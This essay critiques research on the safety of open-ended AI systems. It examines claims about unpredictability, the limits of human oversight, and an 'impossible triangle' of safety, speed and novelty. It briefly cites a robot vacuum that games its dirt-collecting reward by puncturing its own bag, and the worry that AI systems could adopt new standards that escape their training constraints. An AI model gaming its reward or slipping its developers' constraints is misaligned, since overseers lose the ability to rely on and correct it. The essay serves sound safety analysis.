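This claim is about how systems work, and it may well be true of many of them, but it isn't true of everything that counts as open-ended under the definition that Sheth and colleagues adopt. AlphaGo, which Hughes and colleagues use as their leading example of an open-ended system, had the fixed, simple objective of winning at Go. People who knew that objective could forecast that later versions would win more games, though not which moves they would play.

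Knowing a system's reward can also mislead someone trying to predict its behavior. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt and discovers that it can puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. A designer who expected this reward to produce a clean floor would have been wrong.

### Who has to make the forecast

Sheth and colleagues present their unpredictability result as holding for any observer. If they mean any observer for whom the system is open-ended, the claim adds nothing to the definition. If they mean every observer, the claim is false, because one observer may be able to predict what another cannot.

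Some of their own proposals depend on this possibility. They suggest that a specialised system, perhaps itself open-ended, could simulate how another system will develop and assess the risks before any harm occurs. That would be pointless if no observer could predict the system better than the people worried about it. They also propose rules that a system must never break, which would let overseers rely on a coarse property without foreseeing the details.

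Hughes and colleagues give a better reason to focus on one kind of observer. They argue that human observers take priority for safety purposes because people have to provide informed oversight and live with the results. A machine's forecast helps them only if they can get it, understand it and trust it.

But if humans are the observers, the definition leaves out the worst case. Hughes and colleagues point out that when a system's artifacts become too complex for people to understand, the system is no longer learnable for them, and so no longer open-ended. It may also be unsafe, because people can't oversee what they don't understand. A law that applied only to systems that are open-ended for humans would therefore stop applying to a system once people could no longer understand it.

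The fourth step also assumes that safety depends only on forecasting. Someone who couldn't have predicted the recipe for a virus may still recognise it when it appears, and delete it. Sheth and colleagues recommend that people filter artifacts in this way before the system builds on them. Prediction matters most when people must make a decision before they see the artifact, such as whether to start the system, and when an artifact acts before anyone can inspect it. Hughes and colleagues raise the second case when they warn that the danger grows if open-ended systems act immediately in the world.

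### A better argument from practical limits

A more convincing case for concern leaves the definition out and starts from the limits of the people who oversee particular systems.

Forecasts of coarse properties are useful only when the harm depends on properties that coarse, and it may instead depend on a very fine detail. A script that deletes files older than 30 days may differ by a single symbol from one that deletes files newer than 30 days. An overseer who can predict everything in the script except that symbol has a loss of only 1 bit, but cannot tell whether the script will tidy the disk or destroy last month's work.

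The overseers may also have no stronger observer to consult. Running a copy of the system ahead of time can take as many resources as running the original. Nobody can copy the people or markets a system may interact with, and Sheth and colleagues add that small differences in their feedback can make a second run diverge from the first.

Learning may come too late as well. The learnability condition requires forecasts to improve, but it doesn't require them to reach any particular accuracy before the artifact arrives. Suppose a machine prints two things each day, the position of the coin-toss counter and a fresh random code of 50 binary digits. When the machine starts, an observer who knows how it works has an expected log loss of about 54.4 bits on the hundredth printout. The loss falls every day but is still 51 bits on the ninety-ninth day. The machine meets both conditions for open-endedness,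 but watching it never helps anyone guess a code.

Now suppose that the machine releases a toxic gas whenever the code begins with ten zeros. The observer will never know the day of a release in advance, but they know that each day has a 1 in 1,024 chance of one. The chance of at least one release in the first 1,000 days is therefore about 62%, which is enough to justify leaving the machine off.

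Overseers of real systems usually don't know the rate of harm. If the first 1,000 artifacts have all proved harmless, and the chance of harm is the same each time, the overseers can be 95% confident that that chance is below about 0.3%. This is reassuring for a system that writes short stories but not for one that designs viruses. A system that keeps gaining abilities may also become more dangerous, in which case its early record is a poor guide.

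People may not have time to examine the record anyway. Sheth and colleagues mention FunSearch, a program that needed about a million iterations to discover a new method for packing items into bins. Examining each iteration for one minute would take a person more than eight years of full-time work.

Hughes and colleagues argue that if safety failures are inevitable and unpredictable, people should build a combined system of humans and AI that detects failures, responds quickly and becomes stronger as a result. Software companies already do something somewhat like this when they repair a flaw after someone reports it. But the approach requires that people survive the failure and can undo most of its effects, so it suits a program that sometimes suggests a useless proof much better than one that might release an organism.

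*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) gives another reason for concern that doesn't involve prediction error. It argues that if future AI systems could extend their own standards for judging results, this ability would make them both open-ended and difficult to constrain. For example, a developer might train a system to avoid what its current standards count as dangerous, but the system could later adopt new standards. The worry is plausible, though the paper describes its framework as mainly conceptual and calls for controlled experiments.

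None of these premises is true of every open-ended system. For example, a chess program's surprising moves don't injure anyone. The argument is strongest for systems whose artifacts can do serious damage, depend on details that overseers can't check in time, and take effect before anyone can stop them. Developers can address each of these conditions without making the system less novel, for instance by running artifacts in an isolated environment or adding a delay before they take effect.

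### Safety, speed and novelty

Sheth and colleagues also claim that open-ended AI can't have safety, speed and novelty all at once, which they illustrate with an "impossible triangle". Safety here means that the system keeps to its constraints and avoids harmful outcomes, speed is the rate at which it produces artifacts, and novelty is how original the artifacts are. They write that improving any two "necessarily degrades the third", and that this follows from the core properties of open-ended exploration.

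This is too strong as a general rule. If a programmer fixes a fault that made a system both slow and liable to break its own rules, the system becomes faster and safer without producing less novelty. Some constraints also improve safety without reducing speed or novelty. If the danger is hearing damage, an 80-decibel limit makes a machine that invents melodies equally safe whether it composes one tune a day or a thousand, and however strange the tunes are.

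A trade-off does appear when safety depends on people with limited time. Suppose five reviewers each work eight hours a day and need two hours to check a familiar type of bridge design. They can check 20 designs a day. If the designs become so unusual that each takes four hours, they can check only 10. A program that produces 20 a day must then slow down, return to familiar designs, or leave 10 a day unchecked. This is the triangle that Sheth and colleagues describe, but it comes from the limit of 40 hours a day for checking. Five more reviewers, or software that halves the time per design, would remove the conflict at this level of output.

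Sheth and colleagues cite as evidence OpenClaw, an AI agent with a public registry of add-on skills called ClawHub. They report that OpenClaw passed 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch, that ClawHub grew to more than 5,400 skills, and that a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. They take this to suggest that abilities may grow faster than the safety mechanisms that should accompany them.

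The figures fit that suggestion, but they don't establish a three-way trade-off. Sheth and colleagues don't measure how novel the skills were, and having many users doesn't make the system produce artifacts any faster. Ordinary software also has vulnerabilities, and more thorough audits find more of them. To support the claim, researchers would need to compare registries that grew at different speeds, using equally thorough audits and a separate score for novelty.

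Sheth and colleagues draw a moderate conclusion from the triangle. They want developers to decide openly how to balance the three aims, with more freedom for art and games than for drug discovery or robotics. They don't want to limit creativity until safety is fully understood. Some critics fear that caution will slow valuable research, and they reply that early work on safety can prevent both harmful failures and excessive regulation later. This advice is reasonable even if the triangle is not inevitable.

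One of their proposals, a budget for how much successive artifacts may differ, can help without ending novelty. The coin-toss counter stays within such a budget and can still eventually drift any distance, but if a position 100 units away were dangerous, its overseers would have at least 100 steps to stop it. A larger budget would let the counter move faster and leave them less time. However, the method works only if danger grows with distance, and the deletion script shows that a very small change can sometimes be harmful.

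Ecoffet and colleagues suggested experiments that could measure how severe the conflict is. Researchers could run an open-ended search for a while, split it into several copies with different random numbers, and see how far the copies diverge. They could also train a controller to choose the incentives that lead a search to a specified goal, which would test how well anyone can steer it. In a third experiment, they could run a search for new ways for a simulated robot to move, without ever letting it try one that makes the robot crash into a wall. If it found 950 in the time that an unrestricted search needed to find 1,000, avoiding crashes would have reduced the number of new movements found in that time by 5%. If it found only 50, Sheth and colleagues would have much better evidence for a trade-off than OpenClaw provides.
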